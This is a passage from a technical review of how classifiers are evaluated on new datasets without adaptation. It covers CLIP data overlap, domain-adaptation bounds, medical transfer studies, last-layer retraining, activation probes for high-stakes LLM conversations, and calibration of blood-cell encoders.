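The problem grew with CLIP, a 2021 model trained to match images with captions, using about 400 million pairs collected from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search of the training data for copies of images from 35 test datasets. The search found none for nine of the datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, perhaps because the captions often had nothing to do with the test labels. The paper acknowledges that the detector was imperfect and that the copied images might be easier or harder than the rest.

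*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) found even less overlap for a related model trained on public web collections. A copy-detection model searched those collections for the paper's 25,417 test images and proposed 1,195 matching pairs. Manual inspection confirmed 15 overlapping test images, and removing them changed the average retrieval score by at most 0.02 points. Outsiders can't repeat such a check on CLIP because its training data aren't public, as *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) notes. That paper counts six of its own 12 test datasets as possibly overlapping.

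Searching for copies misses images that are only similar, and these may matter more. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls CLIP's original analysis "not rigorous". It reports that even a small subset of the training data had images similar to those in tests of natural shifts, where CLIP does well, and that CLIP's robustness didn't carry over to the paper's other tests. Removing the similar images and retraining is the most direct way to test whether they matter. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, cite a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which retraining CLIP on cleaner data lowered its performance on unfamiliar kinds of images.

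Retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers instead try to make a trained model forget data it has seen. Son and colleagues trained CLIP until it could hardly distinguish images in the DomainNet collection from random noise, while continuing to train it on ordinary captioned pictures. Its accuracy on DomainNet's clip art was 53.0%, compared with 67.0% after the ordinary training alone. But the forgetting also did some general damage, lowering average accuracy on 33 other datasets from 49.7% to 45.5%.

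*Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (Kravets, Chen and Vinay P., 2025) used unlearning to make CLIP forget the datasets that researchers use to test it with a few labelled examples. The performance of 13 adaptation methods then dropped by 55% on average. The paper validated the unlearning against oracle baselines, but some of a drop that large could still come from broader damage to the model. Counting copies probably underestimates how much exposure helps, and unlearning probably overestimates it.

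Exposure to the target domain doesn't always help. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes experiments with CLIP models trained on controlled sets of images. Some models, for example, saw sketches of certain classes in training and then had to recognise sketches of other classes. They often did slightly worse than models that had never seen a sketch in training.

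### Tuning on ImageNet and testing on ten datasets

Researchers who adapt CLIP use a standard test called cross-dataset evaluation. They tune the model on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and test it without further training on ten other datasets, including pets, cars, flowers, textures and satellite images. Many of those datasets' classes aren't in ImageNet, so CLIP receives the target's class names as text. By Xian and colleagues' definition, this is closer to zero-shot learning than to a test on the same classes.

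*RMAdapter* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 67.56% for its own method, compared with 67.00% and 66.61% for the rival methods CoPrompt and MMA. But the ten results it lists for RMAdapter average 67.18%, so the lead over CoPrompt is about 0.2 points, not 0.56. One dataset can also move these averages a lot. CoPrompt is 1.2 points ahead of an older method, PromptSRC, and more than half of that lead comes from the satellite-image dataset, where CoPrompt scored 51.9% and PromptSRC 45.5%.

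All the methods start from CLIP, so any exposure to the ten targets probably raises all their scores, and it could also change their ranking. If CLIP has already learned to classify the targets, the best method may be the one that changes CLIP least while training on ImageNet. RMAdapter has a component designed to limit such changes by penalising the loss of CLIP's original features. Preserving what CLIP has already learned is useful, but it's different from learning something on ImageNet that carries over to satellite images. A result for untuned CLIP would help separate the two, but Lin and colleagues don't include one in this comparison.

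More distant targets might be a better test. When Son and colleagues tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, it performed worse the further a dataset was from ImageNet in its images and class names (correlation −0.76). The adaptation methods they compared performed about equally well on the nearer datasets, but their own method did significantly better on the distant ones.

### Years of work on the same targets

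A team may follow every rule and still benefit from what others learned from the target dataset. This part of the "contradictory" criticism by Mucsányi and colleagues applies to a whole field.

Chance alone can make one method appear better than others that are equally good. Suppose 100 equally good methods are tested, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring method will, on average, look 2.5 points better than it is. Real methods tested on the same images share some of that error, which reduces the effect, but many published gains are smaller than 2.5 points.

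Using a new target is a more convincing defence than adding noise to the scores, which Mucsányi and colleagues also suggest. CLIP's developers could rule out overlap for two of their 35 datasets because the data in them were newer than CLIP's training set. A target collected after a method was finished also can't have influenced its design. But this protection ends once the dataset is public, because developers may train the next base model on it or tune the next method to it.

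So "zero" needs a description of what the target could have influenced. The table gives one for the grape leaf tests and for RMAdapter.

| Part | What to state | Canoski and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Data used for training after pretraining | Source only, but some sources include the target's images | ImageNet only |
| Threshold | Labels used to set it | None, because the highest-scoring class wins | None, for the same reason |
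| Preprocessing | Target information it uses | None, because the averages come from ImageNet | The target's class names |
| Selection | Scores that decided the settings, checkpoint and design | Source validation for the checkpoint; in-domain tests on all the datasets for the design | Settings taken from earlier papers; design variants compared on the same ten datasets and ImageNet |
| Pretraining | Data behind the base model, and any overlap check | ImageNet; overlap checked only between the leaf datasets | CLIP's unpublished web data; overlap possible |

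## Where the lost performance goes

Even when no information leaks from the target dataset, the same zero-adaptation score can come from a badly placed threshold or a poor ranking of examples. An evaluator with some target labels can work out how much of the lost performance each fault explains.

### Two targets with the same score

Suppose a classifier's scores in the source dataset follow a bell curve for each class, with a mean of 0 for negatives, a mean of 2 for positives, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The best threshold is 1, halfway between the means. Someone then tests the unchanged classifier on two target datasets. In target A, every score rises by 1, perhaps because the camera produces brighter images. In target B, the scores of the two classes move closer together.

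| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of negatives | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Mean score of positives | 2 | 3 | 1.64 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 1 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.739 |
| Specificity at threshold 1 | 0.841 | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| Balanced accuracy at threshold 1 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.817 |
| Best threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy at the best threshold | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.739 |

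The balanced accuracy is 0.739 on both targets. On A, the classifier ranks cases as well as it did on the source data, and moving the threshold to 2 recovers all the lost performance. On B, the threshold is already optimal, and the whole loss comes from the greater overlap between the classes.

If a paper reports sensitivity and specificity separately, they can hint at the cause of the loss, since they moved in opposite directions on A and fell together on B. But real targets usually mix the two faults. If the means were 0.7 and 2.3, for example, the unchanged classifier would have a balanced accuracy of 0.761, and the best threshold (1.5) would raise it to 0.788. The threshold would account for 0.027 of the 0.080 drop from the source, and the ranking for the other 0.053.

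When the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC alone determines how well the best threshold can do:

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of N(0, 1) that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.817 gives 0.739, as in target B. Real scores rarely follow exact normal distributions, but readers can use the formula to estimate from a published AUC how much a new threshold could improve performance.

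### Four errors on the target

A bad ranking can itself have several causes. To separate them, an evaluator can measure four errors on the same held-out part of the target, with error defined as 1 minus balanced accuracy:

1. Unchanged: the frozen classifier with its source threshold, which gives the strict result.
2. New threshold: the same classifier with the best threshold for the target.
3. New head: the source-trained network with its features frozen and the best linear classifier for the target on top.
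4. Full training: the same kind of network with every layer trained on the target.

Each step down the list allows more changes, so with unlimited data the error can only fall or stay the same. Here is an invented example.

| | Target error | Improvement | What the improvement points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.35 | | |
| New threshold | 0.30 | 0.05 | A threshold in the wrong place |
| New head | 0.18 | 0.12 | Useful features with the wrong weights |
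| Full training | 0.12 | 0.06 | Features that the network never learned |

The three improvements add up to 0.23. If the classifier's in-domain error on the source was 0.10, its transfer gap is 0.25. The remaining 0.02 arises because the target is slightly harder than the source, even for a network trained on the target.

The error of a network trained fully on the target dataset is an imperfect measure of that dataset's difficulty. The network can learn shortcuts specific to the target, which lower its error and make the source-trained network seem to have missed something useful.

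Small samples make all of these differences harder to measure. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a balanced accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.08, which is larger than two of the three improvements in the table. Testing every version on the same examples cancels some of that noise.

Fitting also adds a bias, because a threshold or head fitted to a few examples is worse than the best possible one. If a small sample put the threshold for target B half a unit too high, balanced accuracy would fall from 0.739 to 0.714, and changing the threshold would seem to do harm. The problem grows with the number of weights fitted. With 2,048 features, a linear head can usually fit any labels on 60 images perfectly, even random ones, so a poor result from such a head is weak evidence that the features are bad. Full training on a few hundred images can do worse than fitting a new head, and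 an evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the network already had all the features it needed.

The evaluator can plot a learning curve by repeating the fit with more and more target labels. If the error is still falling at the largest sample, the best achievable error is probably lower than the measured one.

### A bound on the target error

Theorists have looked at the loss from another direction, by asking how large it can be. Their best-known answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers on the same features:

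target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

Error here means the share of wrong answers. Finite samples add a further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

The divergence d depends only on the inputs, so it can be estimated without labels. Half of d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. A simple way to get a rough estimate is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in the game Name That Dataset with two datasets. If that classifier gets 5% of each dataset wrong, d is at least about 2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 1.8, so ½d is at least about 0.9. The bound then allows a target error above 0.9, which is too loose to be useful. Many pairs of public datasets are probably that easy to tell apart.

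The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both datasets, so training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good one for the target.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier whose two errors add up to λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So its target error is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree there.
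2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. Wherever they disagree on the source, one of them is wrong. So they disagree there at most as often as the source errors of h and h* combined.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus both errors of h*, which are λ.

The same reasoning shows what differences in labelling can do. Suppose two datasets contain the same mix of eye photographs, but their graders give opposite labels to 10% of them. The inputs don't differ, so d is 0. On every photograph in that 10%, an unchanged classifier agrees with one grader and is therefore wrong according to the other. So:

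source error + target error ≥ 0.10

This holds whatever the classifier has learned and however it was trained. If its source error is 2%, its target error is at least 8%.

Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling differences to be small in practice. That assumption is risky for public datasets, because their collectors often followed different labelling rules. A zero-adaptation test counts each resulting disagreement as the classifier's mistake.

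A labelling difference can contribute to almost any of the four errors in the breakdown. If the target's graders call only advanced cases glaucoma, a higher threshold may fix most of the errors. If they pay more attention to a different sign of the disease, a new head may be enough. If they were careless, the errors will remain even after full training. The breakdown therefore shows which repair works, but not always what caused the errors.

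A low divergence doesn't guarantee good performance on the target either. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is a single number. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is perfect on both.

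A developer could make the inputs match by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both datasets then run from 0 to 1, and d is 0. But the positives are the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target, so at every point a classifier is wrong on exactly one dataset. Its source and target errors therefore always add up to 1, which raises λ from 0 to 1.

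Computing the four errors for the same example gives a more hopeful result. A classifier that is perfect on the aligned source has a target error of 1. The best threshold can only lower that to 0.5, by labelling every input positive or every input negative. A new head can reverse the direction and lower the error to 0. The bound concerns using one classifier for both datasets, which a user with target labels doesn't need to do.

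### Glaucoma networks that lost their ranking

The glaucoma study by Rahman and colleagues includes a threshold test. Across its 45 networks (five designs, three source datasets and three random seeds), the mean AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.702 and specificity from 0.870 to 0.506. A bad threshold is an obvious possible cause of such a large drop in specificity.

To check this, the researchers chose a new threshold on a random 10% of the target images (48 to 70 labelled photographs) and tested it on the other 90%. They set it by the same rule as the source threshold and averaged the results over 200 random draws.

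| | Source threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.726 | 0.609 |
| Specificity | 0.506 | 0.670 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.616 | 0.639 |

A loss of sensitivity offset most of the gain in specificity. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.061, so the data are compatible with no gain. Balanced accuracy fell in 7 of the 30 combinations of network, source and target.

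More labels wouldn't have helped much. Balanced accuracy was 0.634, 0.639, 0.644 and 0.645 with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the target images, and by the bell-curve formula, an AUC of 0.702 allows only about 0.646. The networks had averaged 0.85 in-domain. They had lost about 0.23, and a new threshold recovered roughly a tenth of that loss, so their results were much more like target B's than target A's.

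The threshold mattered more for some pairs of datasets. Networks trained on ACRIMA classified most RIM-ONE DL images as glaucoma, with a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.187. The new threshold changed these to 0.606 and 0.602. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.052, which was the largest improvement of any pair.

A new threshold also made the networks more predictable. For EfficientNet-B0, one of the five designs, the standard deviation of specificity across seeds fell from 0.170 to 0.008. A clinic might value knowing what error rates to expect, even if the average hardly changes.

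Each dataset also served as a source, so the in-domain results can stand in for full training. The table gives the AUC on each dataset for networks trained on that dataset and for networks trained on each of the other two separately.

| Target | Trained on another dataset | Trained on the target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | 0.688 | 0.998 | 0.310 |
| RIM-ONE DL | 0.709 | 0.932 | 0.223 |
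| ORIGA | 0.709 | 0.808 | 0.099 |

An AUC of 0.709 is much closer to what training on the target dataset achieves for ORIGA than for RIM-ONE DL. The similar scores in the first column of results therefore don't by themselves show that no dataset is a particularly hard target, as Rahman and colleagues conclude. The differences between target-trained and transferred scores average 0.211, which equals the transfer gap because every dataset in a full matrix is a source as often as it is a target. Differences in difficulty therefore cancel in the average, though not in individual cells.

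Networks trained on ACRIMA had an AUC of 0.998 on ACRIMA but 0.702 on ORIGA, a drop of 0.296. Networks trained on ORIGA reached only 0.808 on it, so about 0.19 of the drop reflects how hard ORIGA is, and training on ORIGA could have prevented the other 0.11 or so.

These ceilings are rough because the in-domain tests had only 73 to 106 images and none of the datasets identifies patients, so images of one person's two eyes may have been divided between the training and test sets. ACRIMA's 0.998 may also depend on shortcuts that work only within ACRIMA. Even networks trained on a fourth dataset, G1020, did hardly better than chance when tested on it.

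One experiment suggests that colour differences between datasets are one cause of the bad ranking. Rahman and colleagues retrained the networks with their colour correction, which matches each image to the average colours of the source. The cross-dataset AUC rose from 0.702 to 0.755, while the in-domain AUC barely changed. Training with stronger random colour changes did equally well, at 0.754. The correction helped most when the target was ACRIMA, which has saturated orange-red images. There it raised the AUC by 0.110 on average. For networks trained on RIM-ONE DL and tested on ACRIMA, the AUC rose from 0.635 to 0.795.

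About a quarter of the transfer gap seems to come from differences in appearance. The study can't show where the rest comes from. The datasets also differ in how tightly the images are cropped and how the experts labelled them, and no one refitted the last layer to see whether the networks still had useful features.

### COVID-19 networks that mostly needed a threshold

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, found almost the opposite pattern. They trained small neural networks to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from vital signs and routine blood tests. Each network used data from one of four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. They set each threshold for a sensitivity of 0.85 and then tried the networks at the other trusts in three ways:

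1. They left the network as it was.
2. They chose a new threshold on the new trust's validation patients, again aiming for 0.85.
3. They fine-tuned the whole network on half of the new trust's training patients and then set the threshold.

The table shows the mean results at each trust. The unchanged network and the one with a new threshold have the same AUC, so they share a column.

| Tested at | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUC, unchanged or new threshold | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, trained at that trust |
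|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.757 | 0.804 | 0.814 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.672 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.710 | 0.883 | 0.861 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

Averaged over the four trusts, the unchanged networks had a sensitivity of 0.75, below the 0.85 they were set for. A new threshold raised it to about 0.83. Fine-tuning did no better, and it raised the mean AUC by only about 0.01.

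Lowering a threshold is enough to raise sensitivity, so the AUCs are more informative than the sensitivities. The unchanged networks ranked patients nearly as well as networks trained at the trust itself, with a mean AUC of 0.878 compared with 0.894, so little ranking performance was lost. The main problem was that the networks missed their intended sensitivity, which a new threshold mostly corrected. The Bedfordshire figures are rough because only 29 of the patients tested there had COVID-19.

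Yang and colleagues call fine-tuning the best method, and it did have the best AUC. But it also used far more data than the other methods. At Portsmouth it used half the training set, about 11,400 patients, which most people would consider more than light adaptation.

The "unchanged" results weren't strictly zero-adaptation either. Yang and colleagues filled in missing values and standardised every measurement using data from the test patients at each trust, because a hospital may not be able to get the source's averages, which come from confidential records. This removed simple differences between trusts, such as in the average white cell count, from the networks' input. With the source's averages, the networks might have done better or worse, and the threshold might have accounted for a different share of the loss. In the glaucoma study, the networks' input included nothing computed from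 the target dataset as a whole.

The same approach did much worse when the hospitals were farther apart. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) tested an Oxford-trained network at two infectious disease hospitals in Vietnam. With the smaller set of measurements that those hospitals recorded, models trained in Oxford had an AUC of about 0.79 on later Oxford patients. The network's AUC was 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi. Its specificity of 0.139 and 0.159 suggests a badly chosen threshold, but changing the threshold would not make the network classify well, because its ranking of patients was close to chance.

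Fine-tuning on some of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City raised the AUC to 0.707 there and, without any Hanoi data, to 0.653 in Hanoi. Networks trained from scratch on the same local patients reached 0.664 and 0.639, so 0.664 was not the ceiling for Ho Chi Minh City. Training from scratch can do worse than fine-tuning when the sample is small, and the hospital had 1,820 patients, of whom the researchers kept 60% for testing.

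Even 0.707 is well below the Oxford result, and differences between the patients probably explain much of the gap. The Vietnamese patients were severely ill, and those without COVID-19 typically had other infectious diseases. In the British emergency departments, the patients without COVID-19 had all sorts of complaints. As Yang and colleagues point out, it is harder to tell COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. Part of the fall in AUC therefore came from the task being harder, and better transfer wouldn't have removed it.

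### Whether the features are still there

Neither of these groups distinguished networks that lack good features from networks whose last layer uses good features badly. People often assumed that networks fail on new data because they have learned the wrong features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

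The experiment used image collections and methods from DomainBed:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on every domain except the target.
2. Freeze it and fit a new linear head, using examples from the source domains and from the target.
3. For comparison, train an entire network on the source domains and the target.
4. Test both on other examples from the target.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own use of target data "cheating", because the strict protocol forbids it. They used it to measure how good the frozen features could be.

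With the new head, accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than the best strict results. It was usually close to that of the network fully trained on all the domains, though about 5 points lower on a few. The new head therefore recovered most of the loss, and full training recovered little more.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also put a linear head with the same access to target data on the original pretrained network, which they hadn't trained on the source domains. This tested whether a linear head would do well on almost any network because networks have so many features. The head didn't reliably do well, so training on the source had evidently built features that were useful on the target, even though the source-trained head didn't use them well.

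This means a low strict score may greatly understate how much of what a network learned carries over. The same point also weakens a common argument about shortcuts, that any feature that reveals the dataset must be a bad one. In the example with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2, the datasets are easy to tell apart, yet a perfect classifier for both exists.

Rosenfeld and colleagues went further and concluded that retraining the last layer on a small amount of target data would be enough for excellent performance. Their experiment shows that a good head exists, but not that a small sample is enough to find one. They didn't restrict the cheating heads to a small sample, and fitting thousands of weights to find a good head is harder with only 50 labels.

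They also looked for better heads without using the target, by rescaling the features of each source domain to a common mean and spread before fitting the head. On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, this raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 69.2%. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the gains from using the target. Good heads are evidently hard to find without the target, even when they are known to exist.

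Later work supports the main finding but also limits it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a simple two-layer network mathematically. Their data had one feature with a stable relation to the label and another whose relation changed between domains. Ordinary training learned both, but it learned the unstable feature faster when that feature predicted the label better in the source. This explains how a network can fail on a target and still contain the features a new head needs. But if training stops before the network has learned the stable feature well, a new head can make little use of it. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalty used in invariant risk minimisation couldn't create new features and depended on the ones ordinary training had already learned.

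Performance can also depend on which layer the head is attached to. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, compared linear classifiers fitted to the earlier layers of frozen networks with a retrained last layer, using plenty of labelled target data for both. For ResNets, a common type of image network, the best earlier layer was better on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points, with the largest difference on digits with misleading colours. For vision transformers, a newer type, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points.

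The last layers of a network apparently discard information that the source task doesn't need. If a new head on the last layer fails, an earlier layer may still contain the missing feature, so an evaluator who wants to know whether the network learned it should test several layers. Uselis and Oh studied shifts within individual datasets, such as added noise or a change in the mix of groups, so the effect could be larger or smaller between separately collected datasets.

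Sometimes a new head does fail because the features aren't there. The clearest case so far is in *Facts in Stats* (2025), where researchers trained a language model on data with little diversity. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on much more diverse data, but performance improved only marginally. When a model had first learned from diverse data, retraining its last layer on the low-diversity data still gave perfect performance. Performance fell once the rest of that model continued training on the low-diversity data too.

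These results suggest that the answer depends on the source data. In most of the DomainBed experiments, the networks trained on several domains at once, which encourages them to learn more than one way of recognising a class. Training on one uniform dataset encourages this less. The ACRIMA networks are a worrying case because they trained on about 490 very similar images, and almost all of the networks ranked the validation images perfectly. Once a shortcut gets every training image right, further training does little to make a network learn about the optic disc. Refitting the ACRIMA networks' last layers on ORIGA or RIM-ONE DL, and then trying earlier layers, would show whether they learned anything about it. This would need more than the 48 to 70 labels that were enough to set a threshold.

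## Whether light adaptation helps, and whether it changes which classifier is best

Light adaptation can raise every classifier's score without changing their ranking. A leaderboard of zero-adaptation scores would then underestimate how well the best classifier will work after adaptation, but would still rank it first. If adaptation changes the ranking, the leaderboard could lead a user who plans to adapt to choose the wrong classifier.

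### When two classifiers swap places

Suppose classifier A scores 75% on a target before adaptation and B scores 70%. B overtakes A if it gains over five points more than A does, so the order depends on how much the gains differ and not on how large they are. If the gains are unrelated to the strict scores, the correlation between the scores before and after adaptation is:

correlation = s / √(s² + g²)

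Here s is the standard deviation of the strict scores across the classifiers, and g is the standard deviation of their gains. If s is 10 points and g is 5, the correlation is 0.89 and the ranking mostly stays the same. If s is only 2 points and g is still 5, as can happen when classifiers score close together on a leaderboard, the correlation is 0.37. In practice, weak classifiers often gain more because they have more room to improve, which narrows the gaps between classifiers and can reverse their order.

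Whether adaptation can change a ranking also depends on the kind of adaptation. A new threshold can change a ranking by balanced accuracy but not one by AUC. A balanced-accuracy ranking could change a lot if it included both classifiers like the COVID-19 networks, which mostly needed a new threshold, and classifiers like the glaucoma networks, which barely benefited from one. Normalisation, a new last layer and fine-tuning can change a ranking by any measure.

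### Probes that overtook a prompted model

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built classifiers to detect high-stakes conversations with a language model. In these conversations, such as requests for medical advice, the model's answer could have serious consequences. The classifiers are probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. The team trained them on about 8,000 conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts and records of models using software tools.

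The probes had a mean AUC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic conversations and about 0.92 on the outside datasets. GPT-4o labelled both the synthetic and outside data, so a difference in labelling rules probably explains little of the drop.

The team also asked Llama-3.3-70B directly whether each conversation was high-stakes. Before adaptation, this prompted model did better than the best probe, which had a mean AUC of 0.916. The paper gives the prompted model's mean AUC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. But the prompted model takes about a million times more compute to run than a probe, which reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

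Four of the outside datasets had a separate development set that the team could use for adaptation. Continuing to train a probe on 32 examples from that set raised its AUC, and the adapted probes overtook the prompted model. Probes first trained on the synthetic data also beat probes trained only on the target examples, even with 256 examples, so the synthetic training was still useful.

The change of order is harder to interpret, because the probe and the prompted model had unequal access to the target. The prompted model received no labelled examples, although its prompt could have included some. It had a little contact with the target, because the team chose its prompt from four wordings by their scores on the development sets. McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller language models on the synthetic conversations, and they list the lack of fine-tuning on target data as a limitation.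 The result shows that a user with some labels can get more from the probe, which takes less compute, than from the prompted model without adaptation. It is unknown whether the probe would still do better if both could use the same labels.

Collecting 32 examples may also take more labelling than it seems. Half of them were high-stakes, and the team had already discarded ambiguous conversations. If 5% of a company's conversations are high-stakes, it would have to label about 320 random conversations to find 16 high-stakes ones.

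### Why some probes need more examples

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes that detect three things: high-stakes conversations (using four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues), replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Most of the study uses synthetic training data, but Checkervarty also trained the probes on real examples from the same sources as the test sets. The table gives the probes' mean AUC.

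| Probe | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 170 | Largest number tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.733 | 0.840 | 0.903 | 0.938 | 0.961 (590) |
| Harmful reply | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.948 (170) |
| Follows instruction | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.932 | 0.969 (300) |

With 80 examples, the probe for harmful replies was within 0.02 of its best result and the high-stakes probe within 0.06. The instruction probe was still 0.18 below its best.

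When training and test examples came from the same dataset, all three probes needed about 9 to 17 examples to get half of the possible improvement, so instruction-following isn't harder to learn within a single dataset. The probes differ in how well they transfer between datasets. A high-stakes probe trained on one dataset had a typical AUC of 0.87 on the others, but an instruction probe had only 0.59. A needless refusal and an answer that contradicts its source are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe on one apparently does little to help it detect the other.

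Checkervarty turns this into a rough rule for how many times more examples a mixed set needs than a set of one kind:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. If T is 1, examples of one kind are enough for all of them, and the multiplier is 1. If T is 0.5, which is chance, each kind needs its own examples, and the multiplier is K. For instructions, with six kinds and a T of 0.59, the rule gives a multiplier of 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes conversations, with four kinds and a T of 0.87, it gives 1.8, and the measured value was 1.5. With real examples, the rule was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 datasets.

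Checkervarty trained every probe from scratch, so these figures don't show how many labels adaptation needs. A probe that has already learned some of the kinds of conversation from its source data should need fewer target examples. But the same reasoning probably applies, so if the target includes several kinds that the source lacked, 32 examples may be enough for one concept and far too few for another.

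### A repair that leaves the order alone

A study of blood cells shows how much adaptation can help without changing any ranking by accuracy. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared 15 encoders, pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. They trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder's features to recognise five types of white blood cell. They used images from one public dataset, Acevedo, for training and images from three others, made with different equipment, for testing. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores of the five classes.

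Every encoder scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out Acevedo images, but macro-F1 fell by 34% to 72% on the other datasets. DinoBloom-L, an encoder built for blood cells, ranked first on Acevedo but tenth on the target dataset MLL23, where it scored 0.552 and the top encoder, RedDino, scored 0.704. The encoders received images 224 pixels wide. With 518-pixel images, DinoBloom-L would have ranked around the middle. It also barely led on Acevedo, where it tied with a smaller DinoBloom to three decimal places.

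The classifiers were also badly overconfident on the targets. Sharma and Tapadiva measured this with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. The error rose from 0.004 on Acevedo to 0.35 on the targets, the same error as a classifier that is 90% confident but right only 55% of the time.

Temperature scaling on the source data barely helped, lowering the error to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated on Acevedo, so the best temperature there was close to 1. With all the target labels, temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.07, and a few labels were nearly as good:

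| Labelled target images | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.351 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 8 | 0.124 |
| 16 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.088 |
| 64 | 0.081 |
| All | 0.074 |

Temperature scaling probably gives the most benefit per label of any method in these studies, and it is certainly worth doing for users who need reliable probabilities. But it never changes which class has the highest probability, so every encoder's macro-F1 and leaderboard rank stayed the same.

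### Normalising without labels

Sharma and Tapadiva also tried adaptation without labels, rescaling each feature using its mean and spread in the target images. Laboratories could do this easily, and it worked when the five cell types were equally common in the target. But more than half the white cells in normal blood are neutrophils. Rescaling lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 when they resampled the targets to imitate normal blood, and by 0.08 when they made 80% of the cells neutrophils.

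An invented example with one feature and two cell types shows why:

1. In the source, neutrophils average 0 and lymphocytes average 10. The two are equally common, so the overall mean is 5, and the classifier uses 5 as its cut-off.
2. A new microscope adds 2 to every cell, so neutrophils average 2 and lymphocytes 12. The right correction is to subtract 2.
3. If the two types are equally common in the target, the overall mean is 7. Matching it to the source mean of 5 means subtracting 2, which is correct.
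4. If 90% of the target cells are neutrophils, the overall mean is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3. Matching it to 5 now means adding 2. Neutrophils end up averaging 4, just below the cut-off, and the classifier mistakes many of them for lymphocytes.

In step 4, the neutrophils were 2 units from where they should be before the adjustment and 4 units away afterwards.

Class-balanced statistics avoid most of this error. The unchanged classifier first gives every target cell a provisional label. The researcher then calculates the mean for each predicted type and averages those means, so each type counts equally. In the example, the average of 2 and 12 is 7 however rare lymphocytes are, so the correction is again to subtract 2. The researcher also measures the spread within each predicted type instead of across all cells.

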